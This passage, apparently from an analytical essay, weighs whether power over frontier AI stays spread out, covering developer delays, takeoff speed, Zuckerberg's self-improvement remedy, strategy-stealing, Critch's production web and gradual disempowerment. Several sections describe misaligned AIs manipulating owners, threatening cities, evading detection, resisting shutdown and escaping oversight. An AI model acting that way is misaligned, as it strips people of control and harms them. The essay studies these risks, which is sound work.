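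On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he considered the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so three weeks of work produced about as much progress as six weeks had then.

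Outsiders cannot verify the delay themselves. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. But the delay was probably real, because the company had also disclosed a delay to investors in an October filing, where a false statement could have had legal consequences. Competitors kept going in the meantime. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

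These events fit the race model fairly well. Developers that led by a few months gave up weeks of that lead, and none announced a pause long enough to lose its position in the race. But the events also count against the most pessimistic version of the argument, in which competition leaves no room for caution.

Competition can also encourage safety in a way the model leaves out. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this happens through recruitment. When candidates tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become more interested in it. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that others then copy the race to superintelligence along with the good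 practices. Both essays accept that a company could set much the same example from second place.

### Slowing down together

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that if competing AI developers agree to slow down, American antitrust law could treat the deal as an illegal agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026).

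Smaller developers have another objection to a slowdown. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that after an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. He puts his institute about six months behind the leaders. A slowdown could therefore make the race safer but still concentrate power, which is a problem for anyone who supports distribution because they fear tyranny.

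A law could bind all developers without a private deal among themselves. Amodei wants Congress to make them wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, replied that the regulator would become a single point of failure and the largest companies would end up writing the rules.

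History gives some reason to doubt that purely voluntary restraint will work. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, which helped keep early genetic engineering from advancing faster than knowledge of its risks, with Boeing, which hid the 737 Max's limitations under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The AI companies' commercial position is much closer to Boeing's.

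Any agreement also requires developers to know what the others are doing. OpenAI has started to publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in the hope of creating a shared standard. In the race model, such information makes things worse because teams that can see a close rival cut corners. But Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that secrecy can prevent the trust an agreement needs. Publishing the figures is probably worthwhile if it leads to common limits, but could be harmful if developers only learn how close the race is.

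A longer pause in AI development requires more developers to take part. Anthropic could pause for six weeks on its own. A six-month pause would need the other leading American companies to join, since they are only a few months behind. The extra year or two that Amodei wants would also need China to take part, because he estimates that Chinese developers are usually six to twelve months behind. President Trump opposes an American slowdown partly for this reason, while Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, has called for a negotiated freeze with China.

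Each additional developer near the front is one more that might refuse to hold back. Drexler counted on this effect to stop AI systems from colluding, but it hinders cooperation among developers just as much. Davidson's preference for two projects over six therefore looks reasonable as long as restraint is voluntary. If a regulator could make every developer comply, the number would matter much less, and a dozen licensed developers under an enforceable limit might race less than two rivals without one.

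### Using AI and building it

The race argument is about how many organizations train frontier models, and most people who get access to AI will never train one. A hospital that uses a finished model doesn't join the race, and neither does a shop that adapts an open-weight model to answer customers' questions. So someone can consistently want nearly everyone to have access to finished models and only a few organizations to train more powerful ones. Amodei's waiting period fits this distinction because it restricts what developers do with a new model in their own research.

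Wide use can still speed up the race. Customers, and investors who expect customers to spend more, pay for the chips and staff for the next model. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, the most any company has raised that way. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames the race on a few companies' pursuit of market share and investors' money. Customers can also leave a developer that falls behind. Before its listing, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. As the market grows, a developer loses more by falling behind, which has much the same effect as greater enmity in the model.

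Letting people use a model also helps competitors copy it. They can train their own models on its answers even if the developer keeps the weights secret, and open weights make copying easier still. Copying shrinks the leader's advantage, which leaves the leader less time to spend on safety. It might also weaken the incentive to race, because a company earns less from being first if others catch up within months. But investors put $81 billion into Anthropic although its American rivals were rarely more than a few months ahead or behind, so copying has not yet removed much of that incentive. Delaying the release of a model's weights would preserve some of the leader's time for safety work and give defenders a chance to fix their software.

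## Whether power over AI would stay spread out

A dozen developers could start out roughly equal, and one could still come to dominate the rest. Everyone would then face the dangers of a single superintelligence despite the distributed start. Whether this happens depends largely on how fast the leading developer improves its AI and how fast its competitors can copy the improvements.

### From a small lead to a decisive one

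Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known argument that one project could get far ahead of the others. Bostrom treats an AI's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Once the AI supplies most of it, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next, and progress speeds up unless the remaining problems get harder just as quickly.

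He then compares the length of this takeoff, the climb from roughly human ability to superintelligence, with the usual time gap between competitors. In past races for important technologies, such as the atomic bomb, the runner-up was typically a few months to a few years behind. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish it before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it lasts months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

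A project that builds superintelligence far enough ahead of its rivals would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The people running it might choose not to use that advantage, but others would have little influence over that decision.

The economist Robin Hanson had argued against this picture in 2008, in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI could improve itself, largely alone, until it far surpassed the rest of the world. He argued that a few changes to the design of a mind might matter enormously, because human brains are fairly similar to chimpanzee brains, yet the difference gave humans control of the planet.

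Hanson expected progress to come from many innovations, with no group responsible for more than a small share. Innovations leak because staff change jobs and competitors study each other's products. Companies also trade them, since a firm that sells its tools and buys other firms' tools usually grows faster than one that tries to make everything itself. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart hoped better computer tools would help his team build even better ones. The ideas spread around the world, but his laboratory did not become dominant.

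Events since 2008 mostly fit Hanson's view. Frontier AI requires huge data centres and many suppliers, and competitors copy innovations within months. But the debate was mainly about what happens when an AI improves itself without human help, and Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that this hasn't happened yet. Innovations also take time to leak, so leaks protect competitors only if the leader can't get too far ahead in the meantime.

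### Four months behind

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers' AI systems double in capability every four months and one developer is four months behind the other. As long as the doubling time stays the same, the leader's system is always twice as capable, but the absolute gap grows. If the leader starts at 2 on an imaginary capability scale and the runner-up at 1, the gap grows from 1 to 2 after four months and 4 after eight.

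Now suppose progress speeds up as capability grows. Capability takes four months to go from 1 to 2, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The runner-up follows the same path, always four months behind the leader.

| Months from the start | Fixed doubling time: leader | Fixed doubling time: runner-up | Shrinking doubling time: leader | Shrinking doubling time: runner-up | Leader's advantage when doubling time shrinks |
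|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 5.4 | 2 | 2.7 times |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 29 | 5.4 | 5.3 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.7 | 153 | 11 | 14 times |
| 11 | 13 | 6.7 | 815 | 17 | 49 times |

If the doubling time kept shrinking, the leader's capability would become infinite in month 12, which is impossible. Shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments would slow it down before then. The outcome depends on whether the leader is three times or three hundred times as capable as the runner-up when that happens.

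If AI progress speeds up, a developer that stays four months behind the leader can fall much further behind in capability. The number of capability doublings in those four months is therefore a more useful measure of the gap than the delay itself. If capability doubled every month, the leader would be four doublings ahead, or 16 times as capable. Competitors' ability to copy advances within months protects them fairly well today, but it would protect them much less at that pace.

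A constant twofold advantage isn't necessarily safe either. The leader would reach every dangerous level of capability four months before anyone else, and if one of those levels let it disable its rivals' computers, it might have enough time to do so. But even a 49-fold advantage on this scale wouldn't guarantee domination, since a country with much weaker AI could still have nuclear weapons.

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed within a year, which is some evidence of acceleration. Whether the acceleration will continue is a major disagreement between Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicts a self-improvement loop within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over research gradually, and they point out that established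 ideas can be harder to replace in fields with a lot of papers.

The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but says exponential growth can be both gradual and very fast. It also expects AI companies to adopt new models faster than anyone else, because they face little regulation and know how to use their own products. If so, an AI company could adopt several new models while a hospital was still deciding whether to approve the first.

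### Zuckerberg's hundredfold problem

Mark Zuckerberg bases his case for distribution on a balance of power, but he admits in Meta's essay that recursive self-improvement could destroy that balance. An AI that worked on its own efficiency might in theory get 100 times or more as much intelligence from each gigawatt. It could then have more power than everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computing power, and become the single superintelligence he fears. He doesn't propose banning such research, because he thinks any laboratory that refused to let its AI do a substantial amount of it would fall behind.

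His remedy is for Meta, other developers and cloud companies to build much more computing capacity. They would use enough of it for AI self-improvement to remain competitive and commit the "significant majority" to people's own goals. He also considers that several laboratories' systems might start improving themselves at about the same time and keep one another in check, but he is reluctant to rely on the benevolence of AI that people don't direct.

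The remedy looks weak because a system with a small share of the world's computing power could outweigh all others if it used that power much more efficiently. If a system has a share s and gets m times as much intelligence from each unit of computing power as others do, it outweighs everyone else combined when s × m is greater than 1 − s. If m is 100, a share of just under 1% is enough. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had around 20% to 30% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025.

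Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of the world's computing power serves people's goals and five laboratories each use 4% for self-improvement. If one laboratory discovers the hundredfold gain and applies it to its 4%, it has about four times as much effective computing power as everyone else combined. If everyone receives the improvement, people's agents still have most of the power. So the remedy depends more on how quickly the companies share what their self-improving systems discover than on how they divide their computing power.

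Zuckerberg gives a good reason to doubt that laboratories would share a breakthrough quickly. He says that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable" in this industry, so a laboratory that found a hundredfold improvement would want to keep it secret for as long as possible. Even if laboratories did share their breakthroughs, computing power that serves people's goals may not counterbalance a dangerous system. Millions of agents that plan recipes and design toys won't restrain a rival's superintelligence unless someone redirects them, and the companies that run the data centres would be best placed to do that.

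Outsiders would also struggle to verify the division. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five frontier developers use, but its figures combine research, training and serving customers.

The hundredfold gain is hypothetical, and if Naam is right that extra copies of an AI mostly add speed, 100 times as much effective computing power may not bring 100 times as much ability to solve hard problems. But if Zuckerberg takes the figure seriously, he should want a strict limit on each self-improving system's share of the world's computing power, perhaps below 1%, and inspectors to enforce it. That limit would conflict with his wish to keep every laboratory competitive.

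Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded more worried on 22 November 2026. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as writing that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". He opposed a "handover" of society to AI and thought avoiding one would probably require the whole industry to change course. Zuckerberg's essay said that letting an AI direct its own goals isn't inherently harmful as long as the balance of power favours people. Wang's warning makes that harder to accept, because the balance could not favour people for long if people lost control of the strongest systems.

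Wang thinks AI will soon be able to automate its own research, which he called "much less intellectually demanding than solving the Riemann Hypothesis", according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). An Anthropic mathematician had just claimed to have proved the hypothesis with Claude's help, but Common Dreams reported that the proof was still unverified. Wang also said that AI still lacks specialized know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. These resemble the many separate pieces of progress that Hanson described, and no single company has all of them.

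The day after his warning, Wang repeated Zuckerberg's call for laboratories to use most of their computing power for people and customers. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noted that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or that the government should intervene. Without a slowdown or government intervention, Meta's position depends on competitors voluntarily giving up some of the research they think they need to win.

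### Who leads, and who owns the chips

Public models give the best evidence that power is still spread out. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one capability index. GPT-4 led that index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 more models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference well within the margin of error.

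This count exaggerates how often one company overtakes another, because it includes cases where a company's new model overtakes its old one. OpenAI led for more than six months, first with o1-mini for 96 days and then with o1 for 98. Epoch also counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one too small to be statistically significant.

Open-weight models are a little further behind. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026 they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch counts an open model as caught up if an earlier leader isn't significantly better. If the open model had to score higher, the delay would be six months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of reasoning about furniture assembly on which the delay was about seven months.

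Four months may be an underestimate. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers focus more on the public tests. The comparison also leaves out unreleased models, which are the most likely to give a company a secret lead.

Ownership of computing power is much more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Many developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, depend almost entirely on these companies, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. Five competing owners are not a monopoly, but together they could exclude most of the world from frontier development.

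As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *The largest AI data centers by power capacity* (2026) ranked the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 megawatts, which is more than the city of San Diego uses on average. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 was second, at 946 megawatts. Another Epoch AI page puts Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 megawatts, so the order is uncertain. Microsoft plans a site of more than 2,200 megawatts in Wisconsin for 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Comparing two sites doesn't show how much computing power China has altogether, but it suggests that few countries could quickly build a rival to the largest American sites.

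So far, no company has had the largest AI data center for long. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI reports that several companies have held the record. Rivals also rent computing capacity to one another. For example, Anthropic uses Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns. Such deals help several developers stay close to the leader, although the owner of the chips could decline to renew them.

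Companies also use their best models before the public can. In June, after Anthropic had given partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Other AI tools may have found some of the flaws, but the increase suggests that early access can be a large advantage. In this case, the partners used it to protect everyone else's software.

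Even Meta holds models back. The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI* reported in 2025 that Zuckerberg had become more cautious about which models to publish. Wang said in November that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months over safety. While a company is withholding a model, outsiders can't easily tell a safety delay from the permanent secrecy that Zuckerberg fears.

AI also does a growing share of the laboratories' own research. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) said that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so the exact figure may be unreliable. But if the trend is real, the feedback that Bostrom described is getting stronger while the companies' public models are still close in capability.

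Some advocates of distribution accept that this concentration may last. Alex Komoroske, a technology entrepreneur, wrote in Cosmos Institute's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future* that high costs may make it inevitable that a few companies supply the models. He wants people to own their personal data and be able to move it between AI services. That would make it easier to leave a bad supplier, but wouldn't help much if only one supplier had superintelligence.

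### When one project could dictate terms

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* explains how the form of an intelligence explosion affects the power of the first project to build AGI. Faster progress leaves competitors further behind. How long it lasts also matters, because a short burst might end before the leader was much more capable. And the more the project can do without outside suppliers, the fewer people can stop it.

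AI companies' dependence on suppliers currently provides some protection on the last point. A cloud company could cut off OpenAI or Anthropic, and chip manufacturers could stop selling to the cloud company. Google is less exposed because it designs its own AI chips and owns many of its data centres, but it still relies on other companies to manufacture the chips. These checks work only if suppliers notice what is happening and refuse to continue. A supplier that owned shares in the leading project, or feared being left out, might prefer to help it.

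Whether power stays spread out also depends on who runs the project. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can take control of it. If a government ran the project, other countries could threaten war or withhold essential chip-making equipment until it shared its model. These threats would be less likely to work against a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain and most of the powerful countries. However, a coalition may be less likely to become a dictatorship, since its members can oppose one another.

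A government can restrain a company only if it knows what the company has built. Zuckerberg proposes that laboratories share versions of their models with the government during training. That would make it harder for a laboratory to hide a lead from officials. It would also give officials powerful AI before the public had it, so the proposal might prevent a corporate takeover but make a government takeover easier.

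If the first project gained a decisive strategic advantage, it could still publish its model or give other countries access, but the balance of power would then depend on its willingness to share.

### Signs that dispersion is ending

A widening gap between companies' internal models and their public ones would be an important warning. Regulators could require each frontier developer to report when it first uses a model for its own research, when it releases the model and how much better the model is than the best public one. They should also ask what the company does with the model before release. A company gains little by withholding a model for six months if it doesn't use it for research, but if it spends that time using the model to build the next one, it could get further ahead each time even if it eventually releases every model.

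A lengthening lead is easier to see, as long as people measure it by company and compare it with the speed of progress. Epoch's estimate of the average delay for open models rose from three months, in a study covering 2023 to October 2025, to four months in early 2026. The change is small, and open models aren't the leader's closest rivals, so it doesn't show that anyone is escaping competition. It would be more worrying if one company stayed clearly ahead for a year, or if its nearest rival remained four months behind while doubling times fell.

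Access to chips may fall even if companies keep publishing their models. Clark's newsletter discusses the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that computing power might become more than ten times as expensive in the coming years. Anyone could still download an open model, but fewer people could afford to run it, and small developers would have even less chance of training a competitor. Meta promises free access for everyone and an auction for extra computing power, but the highest bidder might be a laboratory improving its own AI.

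High prices could just mean that many people want to use AI. They would be stronger evidence of concentration if the leading developer's share of the world's chips also rose, or if data-centre owners stopped renting to its rivals. For example, SpaceXAI might refuse to renew Anthropic's use of Colossus 1, which would be a sign of concentration unless Anthropic had found a better supplier.

Governments may not have long to respond. In the example with shrinking doubling times, the leader was less than three times as capable as the runner-up after four months, but 49 times as capable after eleven. If governments waited until the lead was unmistakable, they would have only a few months left to stop it, so they would need to agree in advance on what to do and who would have the authority to do it.

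## Whether people would keep control if everyone had AI agents

Even if no developer pulls far ahead, no AI system rebels, and everyone has an agent that does what its owner asks, people could still end up in a world that hardly anyone wanted. Drivers who each take the quickest route can create a traffic jam in much the same way. The danger is greatest if businesses and governments stop needing people, because much of what they do for people today depends on that need.

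### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made perhaps the best argument that people would keep control. In a 2019 essay, he imagined that a misaligned AI controlled 1% of the world's resources and people controlled the other 99%. If people formed 99 equal groups, each with an AI as good as the misaligned one, each group should gain about as much influence over the future as the misaligned AI did, so people would keep about 99% of the total influence.

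Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources could use a similar one. If the AI invests in robot factories, for example, the people can too. People don't yet know what they will want in the long run, so the influence has to be flexible, meaning that they can decide later what to do with it.

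The name comes from game theory. In some games, such as Hex, an extra move never hurts, so the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. But this proof doesn't provide a strategy, and people competing with an AI would have to find one.

They would need aligned AI that was about as capable as the misaligned kind, and they would have to use it to build up influence. The rival must also have no special advantage over human beings. Christiano listed ways in which the assumption could fail, including these:

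- Alignment may be too hard or too expensive. If an obedient AI is much less capable than a misaligned one, people can't copy what the misaligned one does. Errors could also build up as each generation of AI designs the next.
- Human bodies are fragile. An engineered virus can kill people but not software, so people have to pay for protection that an AI doesn't need.
- People are open to persuasion. An owner who talks to a manipulative AI every day may come to want what it wants.
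- A misaligned AI may bargain harder. It could threaten whole cities, and people might have nothing comparable to threaten in return.
- It may also be more reckless. An AI that expected to lose might accept an even chance of destroying the world or ruling it, and people would be foolish to copy that.
- Misaligned AIs may unite more easily than people do.
- People want other things besides influence over the distant future.

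The last problem could matter a lot. Suppose the misaligned AI starts with 1% of the resources and invests all of them in gaining influence, while people invest a tenth of their 99% and spend the rest on enjoying life. The AI then makes about 9% of the total investment in influence.

Critics of the essay worried that an obedient agent would go along with its owner's mistakes, so someone who used an agent only for short-term errands would fall behind an AI with a plan for the next century. Christiano replied that owners can tell their agents to make money and to keep the owners in control of it. That seems right, but owners may find it hard to check whether they are still in control, especially once an agent's business becomes too complicated for them to follow.

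### The production web

The competitors people have to keep up with might be ordinary companies. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine causes it. In the main one, software companies sell an AI assistant that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Within a few years, the most automated companies give nearly all their workers generous payoffs and replace them with AI and robots.

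These companies mine, build and manufacture for one another. Critch calls them a production web because together they can operate without supplies from other companies. They stop using ordinary money because human-run banks are too slow, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. People get plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies have harmed anyone. Even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone understands the danger, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines don't.

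Critch then changes the details of the story, but the ending stays the same because competition rewards whichever company or country removes people next. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, persuading one company to keep its human managers would do little to stop the others.

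One reader of this story pointed out that a company whose AI served its shareholders could also be fully automated and trade just as fast, and asked why such a company would use its resources against their interests. The story doesn't fully address this case, because its companies' true objectives are opaque products of their training, and by the end their AI systems are no longer obedient in any useful sense.

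Obedient AI wouldn't remove the problem completely, though, because a company can profit from harm that falls mostly on other people. Suppose there are 1,000 companies, each with a different group of owners. Each company can make an extra $1 million by polluting, which does $5 million of damage spread evenly across all the groups. Each company's pollution costs its own owners only $5,000, so an AI that faithfully served them would pollute. If all 1,000 companies do this, each group gains $1 million and loses $5 million, even though every AI is aligned with its owners.

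Critch therefore wants people both to build AI systems that strongly prefer not to marginalize humanity and to reduce the competitive pressure on companies. In the example, an enforceable ban on pollution would benefit everyone, and the companies' agents might help negotiate it.

### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to culture and the state in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think people influence large institutions partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a product, and partly because institutions need their work and thought. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

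Businesses sell coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because they have jobs. Consumer spending is around 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. If AI does the work instead, less of the economy will respond to what people want.

People might still get richer for a while. Suppose, with invented numbers, that their spending doubles while the whole economy grows twentyfold. Their share would fall from 70% to 7%. If AI-run businesses then bid up the price of land fivefold, people could afford only 40% as much land as before. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people are comfortable but have less and less influence, and absolute disempowerment when they struggle to meet basic needs. The example shows how the first can lead to the second.

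Culture has depended on people to spread its ideas, so an ideology that ruined the society that adopted it tended to disappear too. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another, so a harmful idea might survive without people. Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, is an early example, though it did little harm. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became part of the training data for later models. Even models from other companies could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

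Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and apply the law, so they have a reason to educate citizens and listen to them. An automated state would have less reason to do either, even if nobody planned to seize power. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to determine which laws to pass and what existing laws meant.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that if a healthy government tried to correct an unhealthy economy, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, people would depend on the state for money just as the state stopped depending on them. Similarly, a government that restricted harmful AI-made media would gain more control over what its citizens heard. Giving voters more power over the state would leave it more exposed to whatever had influenced the voters. Companies that profited from automation could also use the money to change laws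 and attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

Pensioners are weak evidence against this theory. Most no longer work, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote. But pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who expect to grow old themselves, so their treatment shows little about a world in which nobody's work mattered.

### Which AI systems would spread

Competition might also favour AI systems that pay little attention to human interests. Hendrycks (2023) explains in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that evolution requires only that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others, so it can happen outside biology. AI systems will probably meet all these conditions, because companies will use different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever works best.

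Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to do better. Systems that are hard to switch off would also last longer, whether or not they had a goal of surviving. Developers or AI systems could produce many generations of AI in the decades that one human generation takes.

How quickly careless AI would take over depends on how much faster it lets companies grow. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that companies with careless AI start with 1% of the market and grow by 10% a year, while careful companies grow by 5%. The careless companies would need about 99 years to reach half the market. If fines reduced their growth to 7.5%, they would need about 195 years. If AI sped up the whole economy, so that careless companies doubled in size every year and careful ones grew by 50%, they would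 need about 16 years.

Hendrycks argues more convincingly that selection will happen than that it will favour selfish systems. People turned wolves into dogs by keeping the animals that got on well with them, and customers might likewise keep choosing AI that serves them well. But Hendrycks points out that an AI can also spread by only appearing useful. This is a serious problem in fields like financial advice, where a customer may not discover a mistake for years, and a smaller one with software that crashes when it's wrong.

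There is also less variation for selection to act on if most agents run on a few companies' models and get the same updates. Millions of people altering open-weight models would create much more variety, including some systems with no restrictions. Wide distribution therefore makes it easier for selection to operate, although the same variety can protect against shared failures.

### Keeping people useful

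Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine oppose central control in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), although the preceding arguments can seem to favour it. They define the curse as powerful actors losing their incentive to invest in ordinary people once AI can do the work. They compare it to states that neglect their citizens because the government's money comes from oil. In their view, centralizing AI would make the curse worse, because whoever controlled the AI would also control most of what the economy produced.

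Drago and Laine would first reduce the risk of catastrophe, for example by screening DNA orders, so that governments have less reason to take control of AI. They would then spread AI that makes people more productive, along with cheap open models and ways for small businesses to keep control of their own data. Price matters because an AI that cost $20,000 a year could be cheap enough for a company to replace an employee with it, but too expensive for most individuals to use themselves. Finally, they want stronger democracies, with faster courts and legislatures.

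Drago and Laine admit that these tools won't keep people competitive forever. They hope the tools will last long enough for many people to own part of the AI economy before their work loses its value. In 2025 they thought people had at least a few years, partly because METR's figures suggested it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete half the time has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. People may therefore have much less time than Drago and Laine expected.

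Some evidence supports the comparison with oil. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner describe a substantial body of research that links oil to autocracy, weak institutions, civil conflict and slower growth. But oil doesn't always have these effects. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and it has remained one. Its example is a good reason to strengthen institutions before most income comes from AI. The example is less reassuring about full automation, because Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and serve in its army.

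### Agents, shares and laws

Personal agents could help people bargain with companies and governments. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people faithfully while keeping up with faster competitors. For example, a tenant's agent could compare a lease with thousands of others and organize everyone in the building. Drago and Laine imagine agents that also earn money for their owners by using each owner's judgment and local knowledge.

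But an agent can only bargain with what its owner has to offer. If AI can do a job for $5,000 a year, an employer won't pay a person $30,000 for the same work, however skilled that person's agent is. Agents would be more useful to people who still had something that others needed, such as votes, land or data. Agents might also make large agreements possible. The agents of the 1,000 companies in the pollution example could work out a deal too complicated for their owners to negotiate, but the companies would still need an inspector to catch any that cheated.

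Drago and Laine propose, among other measures, a public fund that would own part of highly automated companies and pay some of the profits to everyone. If the payments were large enough, people who lost their wages would still have money to spend, so businesses would still have a reason to serve them.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owning capital is enough to keep power. They cite Millidge's example of English landowners, who had a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. A public fund could partly avoid the landowners' mistake by owning shares in new industries. The fund's main weakness is that its ownership depends on courts and police. If the state no longer needed its citizens, it could cut or stop the fund's payments to them, and people with no other income would find it hard to resist.

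Laws could also limit what agents may do. Drago and Laine would ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on a company's board. Kulveit and colleagues suggest legally requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it. A human director who approved everything the AI recommended might satisfy an oversight law without controlling anything.

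Penalties would have to be large. If an AI can make $1 million for its owner by breaking a rule, and the chance of getting caught is 10%, the fine has to exceed $10 million to make the offence unprofitable. Tying every agent to a legal owner, as Tomašev and colleagues propose, would at least provide someone to fine. But if one country enforced such rules and its neighbours didn't, companies could move, as they do in Critch's story.

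### Signs of drift

*Gradual Disempowerment* contains a simple model of how wages might change, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. The model assumes that AI takes over every task within a fixed time. Wages rise at first, then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks. If this is right, several years of rising wages wouldn't show that workers were safe. But the result could be very different if some valuable work always needed a person.

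*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. The criticism seems fair, because people would keep some of their influence if progress stopped while companies and armies still needed many of them. But AI wouldn't have to become superintelligent for people to gradually lose much of that influence. It would only have to become cheaper and better than people at most of the jobs that now give them influence.

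The political part of the argument has some historical support. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) argues that modern democracy arose from unusual conditions that may not last, and that democratic decline is already visible. Democracies have weakened before without AI, so the current decline shows that they are vulnerable but not that automation is the cause.

Kulveit and colleagues propose checking whether people are losing influence by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads is an early measure of this kind.

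A bank or ministry could test whether its staff can take back control from AI by having them run an important department for a week without it, or by having them overrule the AI and seeing whether the organization could carry out the new decision. Counting decisions can't measure that ability. It would be worrying if the staff passed such a test one year but failed it the next.

### Would a central authority do better?

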